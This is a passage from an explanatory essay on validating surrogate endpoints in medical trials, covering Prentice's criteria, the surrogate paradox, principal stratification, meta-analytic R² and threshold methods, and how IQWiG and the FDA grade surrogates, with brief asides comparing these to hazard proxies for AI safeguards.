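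Few surrogates are likely to meet this criterion. Prentice considers using tumour disappearance as a surrogate for survival in cancer trials. The criterion fails if one treatment has toxic effects that kill patients. It can also fail among patients whose tumours remain, because one treatment may shrink those tumours more than the other.

His example of breast cancer screening is harder still. Researchers wanted to count diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of waiting for deaths. They would have to define "advanced" broadly enough that women without such a diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. But a broader definition makes it harder to meet a second requirement, that screened and unscreened women be equally likely to die once diagnosed with advanced cancer.

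Prentice also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking history might be a reasonable surrogate in a trial of lessons that discourage smoking, but would be useless in a trial of a pill to prevent lung cancer.

### The surrogate paradox

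*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the surrogate paradox as a case in which, on average, the treatment improves the surrogate, improving the surrogate improves the outcome, and yet the treatment worsens the outcome. This can happen even when the treatment has no separate toxic effect, as the following invented example shows.

| Patients per 100 | Surrogate if untreated | Surrogate if treated | Outcome if untreated | Outcome if treated |
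|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Bad | Good | Survive | Survive |
| 20 | Good | Bad | Survive | Die |
| 25 | Good | Good | Survive | Survive |
| 25 | Bad | Bad | Die | Die |
| **Total** | **45 good** | **55 good** | **75 survive** | **55 survive** |

The treatment raises the number of patients with good levels from 45 to 55, but the number of survivors falls from 75 to 55. A good level harms nobody, and the 20 patients in the second row need one to survive. The treatment improves the surrogate in 30 patients who would have lived anyway and worsens it in those 20, so the surrogate improves on average while 20 more patients die.

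Checking the correlation between the surrogate and survival would not have warned anyone. Among the treated patients, all 55 with good levels survive and all 45 with bad levels die, so the surrogate predicts survival perfectly. Among the untreated patients, everyone with a good level survives, compared with 30 of the 55 with bad levels.

Prentice's central criterion does detect the problem. Among patients with bad surrogate levels, 30 of the 55 untreated patients survive and none of the 45 treated patients do. Predicting survival therefore requires knowing which group a patient was in as well as the surrogate level.

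*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox. Patients with better surrogate levels must have better outcomes. The treatment must improve the whole distribution of the surrogate, or at least not worsen it. At every surrogate level, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. The invented example meets the first two conditions but not the third.

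If untreated patients had the treated group's better surrogate levels, and survival at each level stayed the same, their average survival could not fall under the first two conditions. Replacing survival at each level with the treated group's figures could not lower the average either, because under the third condition those figures are no worse. The treatment therefore does not reduce average survival. Unlike Prentice's central criterion, these conditions allow the treatment to have benefits that bypass the surrogate. They are stricter than necessary, however, so a surrogate that fails them may still correctly predict the direction of the treatment's effect on survival.

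*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three situations that can produce the paradox. The treatment may have a direct harmful effect that outweighs its benefit through the surrogate, which is the most likely explanation for the deaths in CAST. An unmeasured factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the surrogate may improve in one set of patients while the outcome depends on what happens in another, as in the table.

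A related problem arises when doctors use a surrogate to decide whom to treat. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) includes an example in which the best rule for the surrogate treats nobody and the best rule for the outcome treats everybody. Even if the surrogate correctly shows whether each kind of patient benefits, a rule based on it can do worse than a lottery when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. For example, a treatment might change the surrogate most in patients whose survival improves by 1 percentage point, and less in an equally large group whose survival improves by 10. With enough doses for half the patients, a rule based on the surrogate would give them all to the first group, for an average gain of 1 point per dose, compared with 5.5 for a lottery.

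### Why one trial can seldom confirm the criteria

In the invented example we know everything about every patient. A real trial is much less informative, even when researchers measure both the surrogate and the outcome.

Freedman and colleagues tested Prentice's central criterion on a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In the trial, 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol received the drug or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. After the first year, 6.9% of the men on the drug and 8.8% of those on placebo had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. The drug lowered the odds of such an event by about 23%. When they compared men with similar cholesterol levels at one year, the estimated reduction was about 12% and no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the data were consistent with the criterion.

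This is a weak conclusion, as they acknowledge. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from about a 33% reduction in the odds to a 14% increase. It includes zero remaining effect, which would mean that cholesterol accounted for the whole benefit. It also includes the original 23% reduction, so the interval on its own leaves it possible that cholesterol accounted for none of the benefit. A separate test on the change between the two estimates suggested that cholesterol explained at least some of it.

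The criterion is difficult to verify because researchers must show that treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate level have no difference in outcomes. A statistical test can detect a difference, but failing to find one doesn't show that there isn't one. Small trials are especially likely to miss a difference, so a surrogate passes more easily in a worse trial. Dividing patients into many surrogate levels makes a miss even more likely, because each comparison then includes fewer people. Researchers can gain power by assuming that any remaining treatment effect is the same at every level, but that assumption may be false. It is false in the table above, where the treatment makes no difference among patients with good levels and a very large difference among those with bad ones.

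The first two criteria also cause a practical problem because they require the treatment to affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Researchers therefore cannot use a trial in which the treatment changed neither, even though a good surrogate should not change when the outcome doesn't.

A larger trial would not solve the problem of hidden common causes. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups similar at the start, but the treatment then changes the surrogate, so treated and untreated patients who end up with the same surrogate level are no longer similar. In the example, the untreated patients with bad levels include 30 hardy people who survive at any level. Treatment moves those 30 to the good-level group and moves 20 vulnerable people to the bad-level group. The patients' constitution, which nobody measured, affects both the surrogate and survival.

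So we can't tell from a failed criterion why it failed. The treatment killed people only by worsening their surrogate levels, but anyone who looked at the patients with bad levels would naturally infer that it had a toxic side effect. A hidden cause can also mask real toxicity, if the treated patients at a given level happen to be hardier than the untreated patients they are compared with.

A treatment can harm some patients even when its surrogate passes the criterion. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, constructed an example in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate and a better surrogate never harms anyone. The criterion holds exactly because, in both the treated and untreated groups, 50% of people with a low surrogate level and 75% of those with a high level have a good outcome. The treatment helps 26.5% of people and harms 23.5%, but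 the averages show only the net gain of 3 percentage points in good outcomes.

Warfarin is a real drug that might work like this. It prevents strokes but can cause fatal bleeding in some patients. If researchers used stroke as a surrogate for survival, they could be wrong about many individual patients even if they were right about the average one.

Some statisticians object to the criterion itself. An earlier analysis had used it to argue that predictors of death could provide nearly three times as much information about a breast cancer trial as the deaths themselves. Begg and Leung, in *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials*, accepted the calculation but thought the result exposed a flaw in the criterion. A less drastic explanation is that the extra information comes from assuming the criterion is true. That assumption rules out treatment effects that bypass the surrogate,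 which leaves less to estimate. The calculation is therefore a poor reason to stop counting deaths when we are unsure whether the criterion holds.

In *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, Buyse (2011) worries that Prentice's definition made researchers too pessimistic about finding any acceptable surrogate. A surrogate that captures most of a treatment's effect may be useful, even though it fails Prentice's requirement to capture all of it.

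### The proportion of the treatment effect explained

Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much of the effect a surrogate captures. The formula is

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate) / (effect before adjusting).

The proportion of the treatment effect explained by the surrogate is 1 if adjusting for the surrogate makes the effect disappear, and 0 if adjusting changes nothing. For cholesterol in the cholestyramine trial, the estimate was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 5.91. That interval is too wide to show whether cholesterol explained little of the benefit or all of it.

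The proportion explained can exceed 100% because it isn't really a proportion. Suppose a drug saves 10 lives by improving the surrogate but causes 5 deaths through a side effect, for a net 5 lives saved. After a perfect adjustment for the surrogate, only the 5 deaths remain, so the proportion explained is 1 − (−5/5), or 200%. A figure far above 100% may therefore mean that the drug does harm that the surrogate doesn't capture.

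The proportion explained can also be negative. In the example with 100 patients, the treatment reduces survival by 20 percentage points. When treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate level are compared, survival is equal at good levels and about 55 points lower with treatment at bad levels. A standard adjustment weights the two levels equally here, which gives an average reduction of about 27 points. The proportion explained is then 1 − 27/20, or roughly −36%, even though every death caused by the treatment occurred through the surrogate. Hidden common causes distort this measure just as they distort the criterion it is based on.

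A trial may also be too imprecise to show how much of the treatment effect a surrogate explains. Freedman and colleagues calculated the chance that a trial would show that a surrogate explained at least half of the effect, assuming that it truly explained all of it. With a correlation of 0.9 between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, as in the cholestyramine trial, the chance is 39% if the treatment effect is twice its standard error (a measure of its statistical uncertainty) and 92% if it is four times its standard error. The chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three quarters of the effect is only 73%, even if the effect is eight times its standard error.

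The effect in the cholestyramine trial was just over two standard errors. To reach four, the investigators would have needed about 13,000 men instead of 3,806. Ordinary drug trials also fall short of four. If a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual 5% significance level, the expected effect is about 3.2 standard errors, so a trial large enough to show that a treatment works may still be too small to validate its surrogate.

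### Principal stratification

The statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a different approach in 2002, which Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making*. Frangakis and Rubin treat each patient as having two potential surrogate levels, S(0) without treatment and S(1) with it, and group patients by this pair of values. The groups are called principal strata, and the four rows of patients in the table above are an example.

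A patient's stratum does not depend on the treatment they receive, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a stratum is fair. This avoids the problem with Prentice's comparison, in which patients with the same observed surrogate level could be very different people.

Frangakis and Rubin require a valid surrogate to satisfy *causal necessity*, meaning that the treatment can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. Patients whose surrogate would be the same with or without treatment, S(0) = S(1), should do equally well either way. A measure that meets this requirement is a principal surrogate. The equivalent for AI would be that a safeguard cannot reduce the hazard without changing the hazard proxy. Frangakis and Rubin also want the surrogate to predict the outcome well in future studies that measure only the surrogate.

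*Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (2015) adds a converse requirement called *causal sufficiency*. Where the treatment changes the surrogate, it must have an average effect on the outcome.

The surrogate in the example with 100 patients satisfies causal necessity, because with or without treatment, the 25 patients whose levels are always good survive and the 25 whose levels are always bad die. It is therefore a principal surrogate, but it still produces the paradox. It fails causal sufficiency, since the 30 patients whose levels improve gain nothing. It also fails Prentice's central criterion, so the two approaches can disagree about the same data. Ma and colleagues note that a surrogate can also meet Prentice's criterion without satisfying causal necessity.

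The main difficulty is that researchers cannot observe the strata, because each patient is either treated or not, and so they see S(0) or S(1) but never both. In the example, a trial would find that of every 100 untreated patients, 45 have good levels and survive, 30 have bad levels and survive, and 25 have bad levels and die. Of every 100 treated patients, 55 have good levels and survive, and 45 have bad levels and die.

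Different causes could produce the same results. Suppose that 45 patients always have good levels, 45 always have bad levels, and the treatment improves the levels of the remaining 10. The 45 with good levels and the 10 whose levels improve survive with or without treatment. Of the 45 with bad levels, 25 die with or without treatment, and the treatment's toxicity kills the other 20. Causal necessity now fails, because all 20 deaths caused by the treatment occur in patients whose surrogate it never changed. A trial that measured only the treatment, surrogate and outcome could not distinguish the two explanations, however many patients it enrolled.

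Researchers can choose between such stories only by adding assumptions. Assuming that the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, for example, would rule out the first story. In a 2011 review of the field, Buyse called principal stratification elegant but thought it had not yet led to convincing applications, largely because these unobserved quantities are hard to estimate.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, take a more cautious approach. They consider a range of ways patients' treated and untreated results could be related, all compatible with the trial, and look for the use of the surrogate that performs best in the worst case. If the data can't rule out a serious mismatch between the surrogate and the outcome, their measure of the surrogate's value shrinks towards zero. The measure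 may therefore undervalue a good surrogate. The worst-case guarantee holds only within the range of relationships that the researchers consider plausible.

Even a surrogate that passes every test in one trial may fail in the next, where researchers measure only the surrogate. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) consider the case where a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. They point out that researchers can check the conditions that rule out this paradox only in the earlier trial, where the outcome was measured. They suggest varying the relationship between surrogate and outcome found in that trial to see how much it would have to change before the new treatment's predicted benefit became a harm. If a small change is enough, the surrogate is a poor basis for a decision. But a single earlier trial cannot show how much the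 relationship usually changes from one treatment to another, so researchers look for evidence across many trials.

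## Why does validation need many trials rather than one?

A trial that measures both endpoints gives one estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and one of its effect on the outcome. Suppose a cancer drug produces a 20% increase in the time before tumours grow and a 10% increase in survival time. Predicting that a drug with a 40% increase in the time before growth will increase survival time by 20% assumes that the ratio between the two effects stays the same. One trial cannot show how far the next drug might depart from that ratio.

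Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed using the differences between trials to validate a surrogate. If drugs that improve the surrogate more also consistently improve the outcome more, researchers can predict a new drug's benefit from its effect on the surrogate and say how uncertain the prediction is.

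### Two stages and two measures

In the first stage, researchers estimate two treatment effects in each trial: α, the effect on the surrogate, and β, the effect on the outcome. Each trial becomes a point on a graph, with α on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical axis. In the second stage, they fit a line through the points:

β = intercept + slope × α + error.

When a new trial has measured only the surrogate, researchers find α, the treatment's effect on the surrogate, on the graph and read β, the predicted effect on the true endpoint, from the line. An ordinary meta-analysis averages trials to get one overall effect, but this method depends on the variation between them. Unlike Prentice's criteria, it doesn't require a detectable treatment effect in any particular trial, so a trial of a drug that changed neither endpoint still adds a useful point near zero.

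The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if knowing α does not help to predict β. Buyse and colleagues also report an individual-level R², which is the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients after adjusting for treatment and trial.

They tried the method on chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with time until the cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival. They had 1,194 patients but only four trials, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, giving them 50 data points. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89. They then used the larger trials to predict the effects on survival in the two smaller ones. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted effects were 0.17 and 0.10, and the observed effects were 0.14 and 0.03. The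 predictions agreed reasonably well with the observations, but the test was not demanding because none of these effects was clearly different from zero.

Their second example was a trial of interferon-alpha for age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys vision. The surrogate was the change in patients' eyesight after six months, and the outcome was the change after a year. Across 36 hospitals, the trial-level R² was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was only 0.48. Buyse and colleagues rejected the surrogate, even though it was the same measurement taken six months earlier.

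The trial-level R² is more relevant to deciding whether to approve a drug, because that decision depends on the drug's effect. The individual-level R² measures how well the surrogate predicts a patient's outcome, but *Assessment of Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate End Point of Overall Survival* (2020) points out that this relationship may reflect only the natural course of the disease. The individual-level R² can also be low for a useful surrogate. For example, a noisy blood test may be a poor predictor for any one patient even though its average across hundreds of patients predicts a drug's effect well.

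A hidden common cause of the surrogate and the outcome could produce a high individual-level R², so Buyse and colleagues go too far in interpreting one as a sign that the two are probably causally linked. The individual-level measure is still useful, because a surrogate that predicted treatment effects but had no relation to patients' own outcomes would need an explanation.

Neither measure shows how large a benefit to expect. The trial-level R² could be 1 with a slope so small that even a large improvement in the surrogate adds only a few days of life. The trial-level R² also depends on which trials researchers include. If all the drugs have similar effects, there is little variation to explain, and even a good surrogate can have a low R².

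### The surrogate threshold effect

An R² of 0.6 or 0.8 is hard to turn into a decision because, as Sofeu and Rondeau (2020) explain in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, no particular value is obviously high enough. They also explain that predicting a treatment's effect on survival from an imperfect surrogate always leaves some uncertainty, because treatments with the same effect on the surrogate differ in their effects on survival. Researchers who measure survival directly can make their estimate as precise as they like by enrolling more patients.

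In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) asked how large an effect on the surrogate must be to predict any effect on the outcome. They defined this threshold as the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the whole prediction interval for the effect on the outcome shows benefit.

Cancer researchers usually express treatment effects as hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events such as deaths occur in the treated and control groups. A ratio of 0.80 for death means patients on the drug die at 80% of the control group's rate. Statisticians use the ratio's natural logarithm, which is zero when the two rates are equal and negative when the drug helps.

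Suppose, as an invented example, that the line through past trials has an intercept of zero and a slope of 0.6, and that the 95% prediction interval extends 0.20 on either side of it. The predicted log hazard ratio for the outcome is then 0.6α, and its least favourable plausible value is 0.6α + 0.20. To predict a benefit, this value must be below zero:

0.6α + 0.20 < 0, so α < −0.33.

A log hazard ratio of −0.33 corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.72, so a drug must reduce the rate of surrogate events by about 28% before researchers can predict any improvement in the outcome.

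| Hazard ratio for the surrogate | Predicted hazard ratio for the outcome | 95% prediction interval | Does it predict a benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.74 to 1.11 | No |
| 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.67 to 1.00 | At the threshold |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.90 | Yes |

The threshold depends heavily on how widely past trials are scattered around the line. With a margin of 0.10 instead of 0.20, a surrogate hazard ratio of 0.85 would be enough, but a margin of 0.40 would require about 0.51, which few drugs achieve. The constant margin is a simplification, because the interval widens when there are few trials or when the new drug's effect on the surrogate is far from the effects in earlier trials.

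The example also treats the new drug's effect on the surrogate as if researchers knew it exactly. A trial can only estimate it, so a cautious decision maker would want the whole confidence interval to be beyond the threshold.

### How agencies grade surrogates

Health technology assessment agencies advise health systems on whether to pay for a treatment. Weir and Taylor describe three levels that many of these agencies use to rank the evidence for a surrogate. The lowest is biological plausibility, and the middle is an association between the surrogate and the outcome among patients. The highest requires randomised trials in which treatment changed both the surrogate and the outcome. These trials should cover the same disease, stage of treatment, class of drug and comparison treatment as the new use.

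Few agencies say how strong the association must be. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 73 agencies in which only 29 had guidance that mentioned surrogates. The UK's agency wants companies to quantify the uncertainty in the relationship, and an Australian working group asked for the slope, the intercept, the trial-level R² and the surrogate threshold effect. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) is the only such body in Europe with numerical cut-offs, according to *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment* (Buch and Schönstein, 2025).

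IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) sets these cut-offs for R, the correlation between the two treatment effects:

- **At least 0.85** (an R² of about 0.72): the surrogate is valid, provided that the validation study is highly reliable.
- **Between 0.7 and 0.85:** its validity is unclear.
- **At most 0.7** (an R² of 0.49): the surrogate is not valid, again provided that the study is highly reliable.

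A correlation of 0.9 may not be enough, because IQWiG also considers its uncertainty. Gillhaus, Goertz and colleagues explain in *Surrogatvalidierung durch Korrelation und Surrogate Threshold Effect* that the entire 95% confidence interval must lie above 0.85 for a pass or below 0.7 for a fail. Any other result counts as unclear.

When validity is unclear, IQWiG uses the surrogate threshold effect. If the new drug's entire 95% confidence interval is beyond the threshold and the validation study is highly reliable, there can be "proof" of an effect on the outcome. If only the narrower 80% interval is beyond it, there can be an "indication". In the invented example, where the threshold is 0.72, a drug with a surrogate hazard ratio of 0.62, a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.75 and an 80% interval of 0.55 to 0.70 would have an indication, because only the 80% interval is entirely below the threshold.

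Other researchers are more lenient. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a 2013 analysis of lung cancer trials, calls any R² above 0.5 "good". An R² of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, barely above the level at which IQWiG considers a surrogate invalid.

Most surrogates in use have not met IQWiG's standard, often because nobody has published the evidence. Weir and Taylor cite a survey of 194 FDA cancer drug authorisations between 1992 and 2019 that relied on surrogates. For 61%, the surveyors found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality. The correlation was at least 0.85 for 5%, between 0.7 and 0.85 for 2%, and at most 0.7 for 16%. For the remaining 17%, validation studies gave varying results.

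Evidence is also scarce outside cancer. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, cites a review of 37 surrogates used in trials for other chronic diseases. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis that linked treatment effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong associations.

Even researchers who try to validate a surrogate don't always have good evidence for their conclusions. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (2020) reviewed studies of this popular surrogate and found 47 that declared it valid. Of these, 24 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no quantitative support.

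### One surrogate in two cancers

Progression-free survival is the time from entering a trial until the cancer grows or the patient dies. It is quicker to measure than overall survival and less affected by treatments that patients receive after the trial drug stops working.

In advanced colorectal cancer, the early evidence for progression-free survival as a surrogate was strong. *Progression-free survival is a surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2007) analysed ten trials with 3,089 patients. The correlation between effects on progression-free and overall survival was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.04). A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the upper limit is a product of the approximation. The surrogate threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.77. Buyse and colleagues also tested their predictions on three later trials of newer drugs,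 and the observed effects on survival were all within the prediction intervals.

However, the correlation of 0.99 depended heavily on one trial. Without that trial, the correlation fell to 0.74, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.04. This changes the surrogate from valid to unclear by IQWiG's cut-offs.

Shi, de Gramont and colleagues (2014) re-examined the question in 22 more recent colorectal trials with 16,762 patients. More than half tested newer drugs that block blood vessel growth or a growth signal in tumours. The R² was between 0.45 and 0.69 (correlations of about 0.67 to 0.83). Shi and colleagues attribute the weaker relationship to better treatment after progression. Patients now lived longer after progression than before it, so later drugs had more influence on when they died. Better treatment can therefore make an unchanged surrogate less reliable.

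The evidence in advanced breast cancer was weaker from the start. *Evaluation of Tumor Response, Disease Control, Progression-Free Survival, and Time to Progression* (Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues, 2008) analysed 11 trials comparing two families of chemotherapy, anthracyclines and taxanes, in 3,953 patients. The correlation between progression-free and overall survival was a moderate 0.69 among individual patients. The correlation between the treatment effects on these two endpoints was 0.48, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 1.30, which includes every positive correlation and many negative ones.

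In one of these trials, cancers progressed after a median of 4.1 months on the taxane and 7.4 months on the anthracycline, with a hazard ratio of 1.69. But the hazard ratio for death was 1.08, a difference that chance could easily explain. Anyone who relied on progression-free survival would have expected many more deaths on the taxane.

Progression-free survival strongly predicted overall survival in early colorectal cancer trials, but later trials showed only a modest relationship. The breast cancer analysis was too imprecise to show whether the surrogate was good or bad, because the two families of drugs had similar effects on survival and left little variation to predict. The contrast between the two cancers is therefore less sharp than Institute for Progress suggests when it describes the surrogate as highly predictive in colorectal cancer and of little validity in breast cancer. Still,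 the breast cancer trials show that doctors could not assume the strong early result from colorectal cancer applied to their patients.

The FDA nevertheless approved bevacizumab, which blocks the growth of blood vessels that feed tumours, for advanced breast cancer based on progression-free survival. According to the Institute for Progress, the FDA later withdrew this approval because confirmatory trials found no effect on overall survival. The drug remained approved for colorectal cancer. Even a precise result from the 11 chemotherapy trials would not have shown in advance whether progression-free survival predicted overall survival for bevacizumab, because none of them tested a drug that works the same way.

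Burzykowski and colleagues found a much closer relationship between two of their surrogates. The effect on tumour response (how many patients' tumours shrank) predicted the effect on progression-free survival with a correlation of 0.96, but neither reliably predicted overall survival. A surrogate can therefore predict another surrogate very well and still be a poor predictor of the final outcome. This matters for AI because researchers can usually compare a hazard proxy only with another proxy.

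Later work on breast cancer has tried a surrogate that occurs closer to death. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* (2026) uses the time until a patient's cancer has progressed a second time. Across 15 trials, the correlation between treatment effects on this surrogate and on overall survival was 0.71, with a confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.89. In nine trials, researchers could compare the first reported results for the surrogate with long-term survival, which is closer to how a regulator would use it. The correlation in those trials was 0.55, and the confidence interval included zero.

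### Few trials and noisy estimates

The trial-level correlation treats each trial as one observation, however many patients it enrols, so five trials with 10,000 patients each give only five data points. With five trials, the observed correlation would have to be about 0.99 for the whole confidence interval to lie above IQWiG's threshold of 0.85, according to the standard formula that Gillhaus and colleagues use. It would have to be about 0.96 with ten trials and about 0.93 with 25.

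Gillhaus and colleagues simulated how often a good surrogate would pass validation. With five trials and a true correlation of 0.9, the chance was below 6%. Raising it to 80% took about 25 trials and a true correlation of 0.95. Buch and Schönstein found that a surrogate is more likely to pass when judged by the surrogate threshold effect, but five trials of 1,000 patients each, with hazard ratios of 0.7 for both endpoints, still led to "proof" only about 40% of the time. They note that five or fewer trials are typically available when Germany first assesses a drug.

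Both teams include employees of drug companies, which would benefit from a more lenient test, but the arithmetic is sound. Failing IQWiG's test is therefore weak evidence against a surrogate. That does not justify accepting the surrogate, because a more lenient test would also accept bad surrogates that happened to look good in five trials.

Buyse and colleagues treated hospitals as separate trials in their ovarian cancer analysis. This gives more data points but little more variety, because hospitals in the same trial test the same drugs under the same protocol. Some of their 50 units were also tiny, with as few as two patients.

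Effects estimated from small units and small trials are partly due to chance. If the patients assigned to a drug happen to have slow-growing cancers, the drug will seem both to delay progression and to extend life, which makes the two effects look more closely related than they are. Burzykowski and colleagues think this explains why an earlier analysis of breast cancer trials, which didn't allow for such errors, found a correlation of 0.87 while they found 0.48. When the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, they can instead hide a real relationship.

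Statisticians can try to separate chance from real differences between trials, but this requires plenty of data. In simulations by Buyse and colleagues where trials differed only slightly, the fitting procedure converged within 20 iterations in 98% of runs with 50 trials, but in only 44% of runs with 10. For the ovarian cancer data, a model that made this separation gave an R² of 0.95, similar to the simpler method's, but its standard error was 0.098 compared with 0.017.

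Researchers can get more data inexpensively by continuing to record clinical outcomes in trials designed around a surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers consider this even when a trial is too small to detect an effect on the outcome. Such a trial still adds a data point for validating the surrogate and may reveal an unexpected harm.

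### A new class of drug

Even when the results of dozens of large trials lie close to the fitted line, researchers still have to assume that the next drug's will too. A prediction interval allows for the differences between past treatments, but not for a side effect that none of them had. Torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol, so a line fitted to statin trials would have predicted fewer heart attacks, but more of the patients who took it died.

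Randomisation within each trial doesn't prevent confounding across trials, because the size of a drug's effect on the surrogate isn't randomised. The drugs that improve the surrogate most may also be newer, or tested in healthier patients, and these differences could account for some of the slope between effects on the surrogate and effects on the clinical outcome.

IQWiG therefore treats validity as something that may be specific to a disease and a type of treatment, and asks anyone applying a result to another disease or type of treatment to justify doing so. Following this strictly makes the shortage of trials worse, because a new class of drug has few trials or none. Combining all classes gives more data points but assumes that the same line fits every class. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships that vary* (2020) describes models in which each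 class can have its own line, but classes with few trials borrow information from the others. How much they should borrow depends on how similar the classes are, which researchers have to judge mostly from biology when a drug has a new mechanism.

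## How do regulators decide that a surrogate is good enough to act on?

Regulators often have to decide about a drug before anyone has run enough trials to validate its surrogate. If they wait, patients with a fatal disease may die without a treatment that works, but if they approve the drug early, patients may take something that does nothing or harms them. The FDA manages this tradeoff by grading surrogates and attaching different conditions to each grade.

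### Grades of evidence

The FDA uses three grades:

| Grade | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Researchers are still studying whether it predicts a benefit | No approval |
| Reasonably likely | A strong biological or epidemiological rationale, but too few clinical data for validation | Accelerated approval, with further trials required |
| Validated | A clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit | Traditional approval |

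US law distinguishes a surrogate "known to predict" clinical benefit from one "reasonably likely to predict" it. The Institute for Progress traces this distinction to Robert Temple, an FDA official who in the 1980s separated surrogates fit for full approval from those that could support provisional use.

Neither phrase has a numerical cut-off like IQWiG's. FDA reviewers weigh the biology, the epidemiology and any trial data case by case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo critical of the agency, notes that FDA officials used to describe meta-analyses of trials as the usual minimum for traditional approval. More recently, they have described a "range of sources" that includes laboratory models and studies of patients outside trials. This flexibility is useful for rare diseases, where a meta-analysis may be impossible, but makes it hard for outsiders to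 check whether a surrogate has met the standard.

### Context of use

The FDA accepts a surrogate only for a particular context of use, meaning the disease, population, type of treatment and decision for which the evidence supports it. For osteoporosis in postmenopausal women, for example, FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists new vertebral fractures. For men with osteoporosis it lists bone density, but only for drugs that have already prevented vertebral fractures in postmenopausal women. Sodium fluoride would not have met that condition, because it raised bone density without preventing those fractures.

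Other entries are much broader. The table lists LDL cholesterol for "lipid-lowering" drugs, a description that would also fit torcetrapib. An entry alone therefore can't justify approval, and the FDA warns developers not to assume that a surrogate accepted for one drug programme will be acceptable in another.

Besides how well a surrogate predicts the outcome, the agency's reviewers consider which treatments patients already have. The same amount of tumour shrinkage might justify approval for a cancer with no other treatment but not for one with several good treatments. The grade therefore depends partly on how much uncertainty reviewers think is worth accepting.

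### The public table

Congress ordered the FDA to publish its accepted surrogates in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA staff compiled the list from past approvals, guidance documents and the records of more than 2,600 meetings with drug developers, according to *Public Posting of a Comprehensive Surrogate Endpoint Table*. The first version, in July 2018, had 101 entries for adults and 56 for children. The agency updates it every six months.

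Each entry in the FDA's list of surrogates gives the disease, the patients, the surrogate, the type of approval and how the drug works, but not the evidence for the surrogate. The Federation of American Scientists objects that developers treat the listed surrogates as accepted regardless of how strong that evidence is. It wants the FDA to add a summary of the evidence and name the clinical outcome that each surrogate should predict.

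For example, the table lists parathyroid hormone, which helps to control calcium in the blood, for traditional approval of some drugs for patients with kidney disease. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) quotes a trial whose investigators had agreed with the FDA to count patients whose hormone level fell by at least 30%. The investigators acknowledged that "no published data specifically document overt clinical benefits" from such a fall. They could cite only observational studies in which patients with very high levels had more deaths and fractures. This is a correlation among patients, the same kind of evidence that existed for HDL cholesterol.

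The FDA's policy is to drop a surrogate if confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit. However, the table still lists delivery before 37 weeks of pregnancy, the surrogate used to approve Makena, a drug that the FDA removed from the market in 2023. Keeping it may be defensible, because Makena did not reduce early births in its confirmatory trial either, so the trial was evidence against the drug and not the surrogate.

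### Accelerated approval

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, at the height of the AIDS epidemic, for drugs that treat serious diseases and meet an unmet need. It works in three steps:

1. The company shows that the drug improves a surrogate that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the FDA allows it to sell the drug.
2. The company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit.
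3. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, or can withdraw it if the trial fails or the company doesn't complete it.

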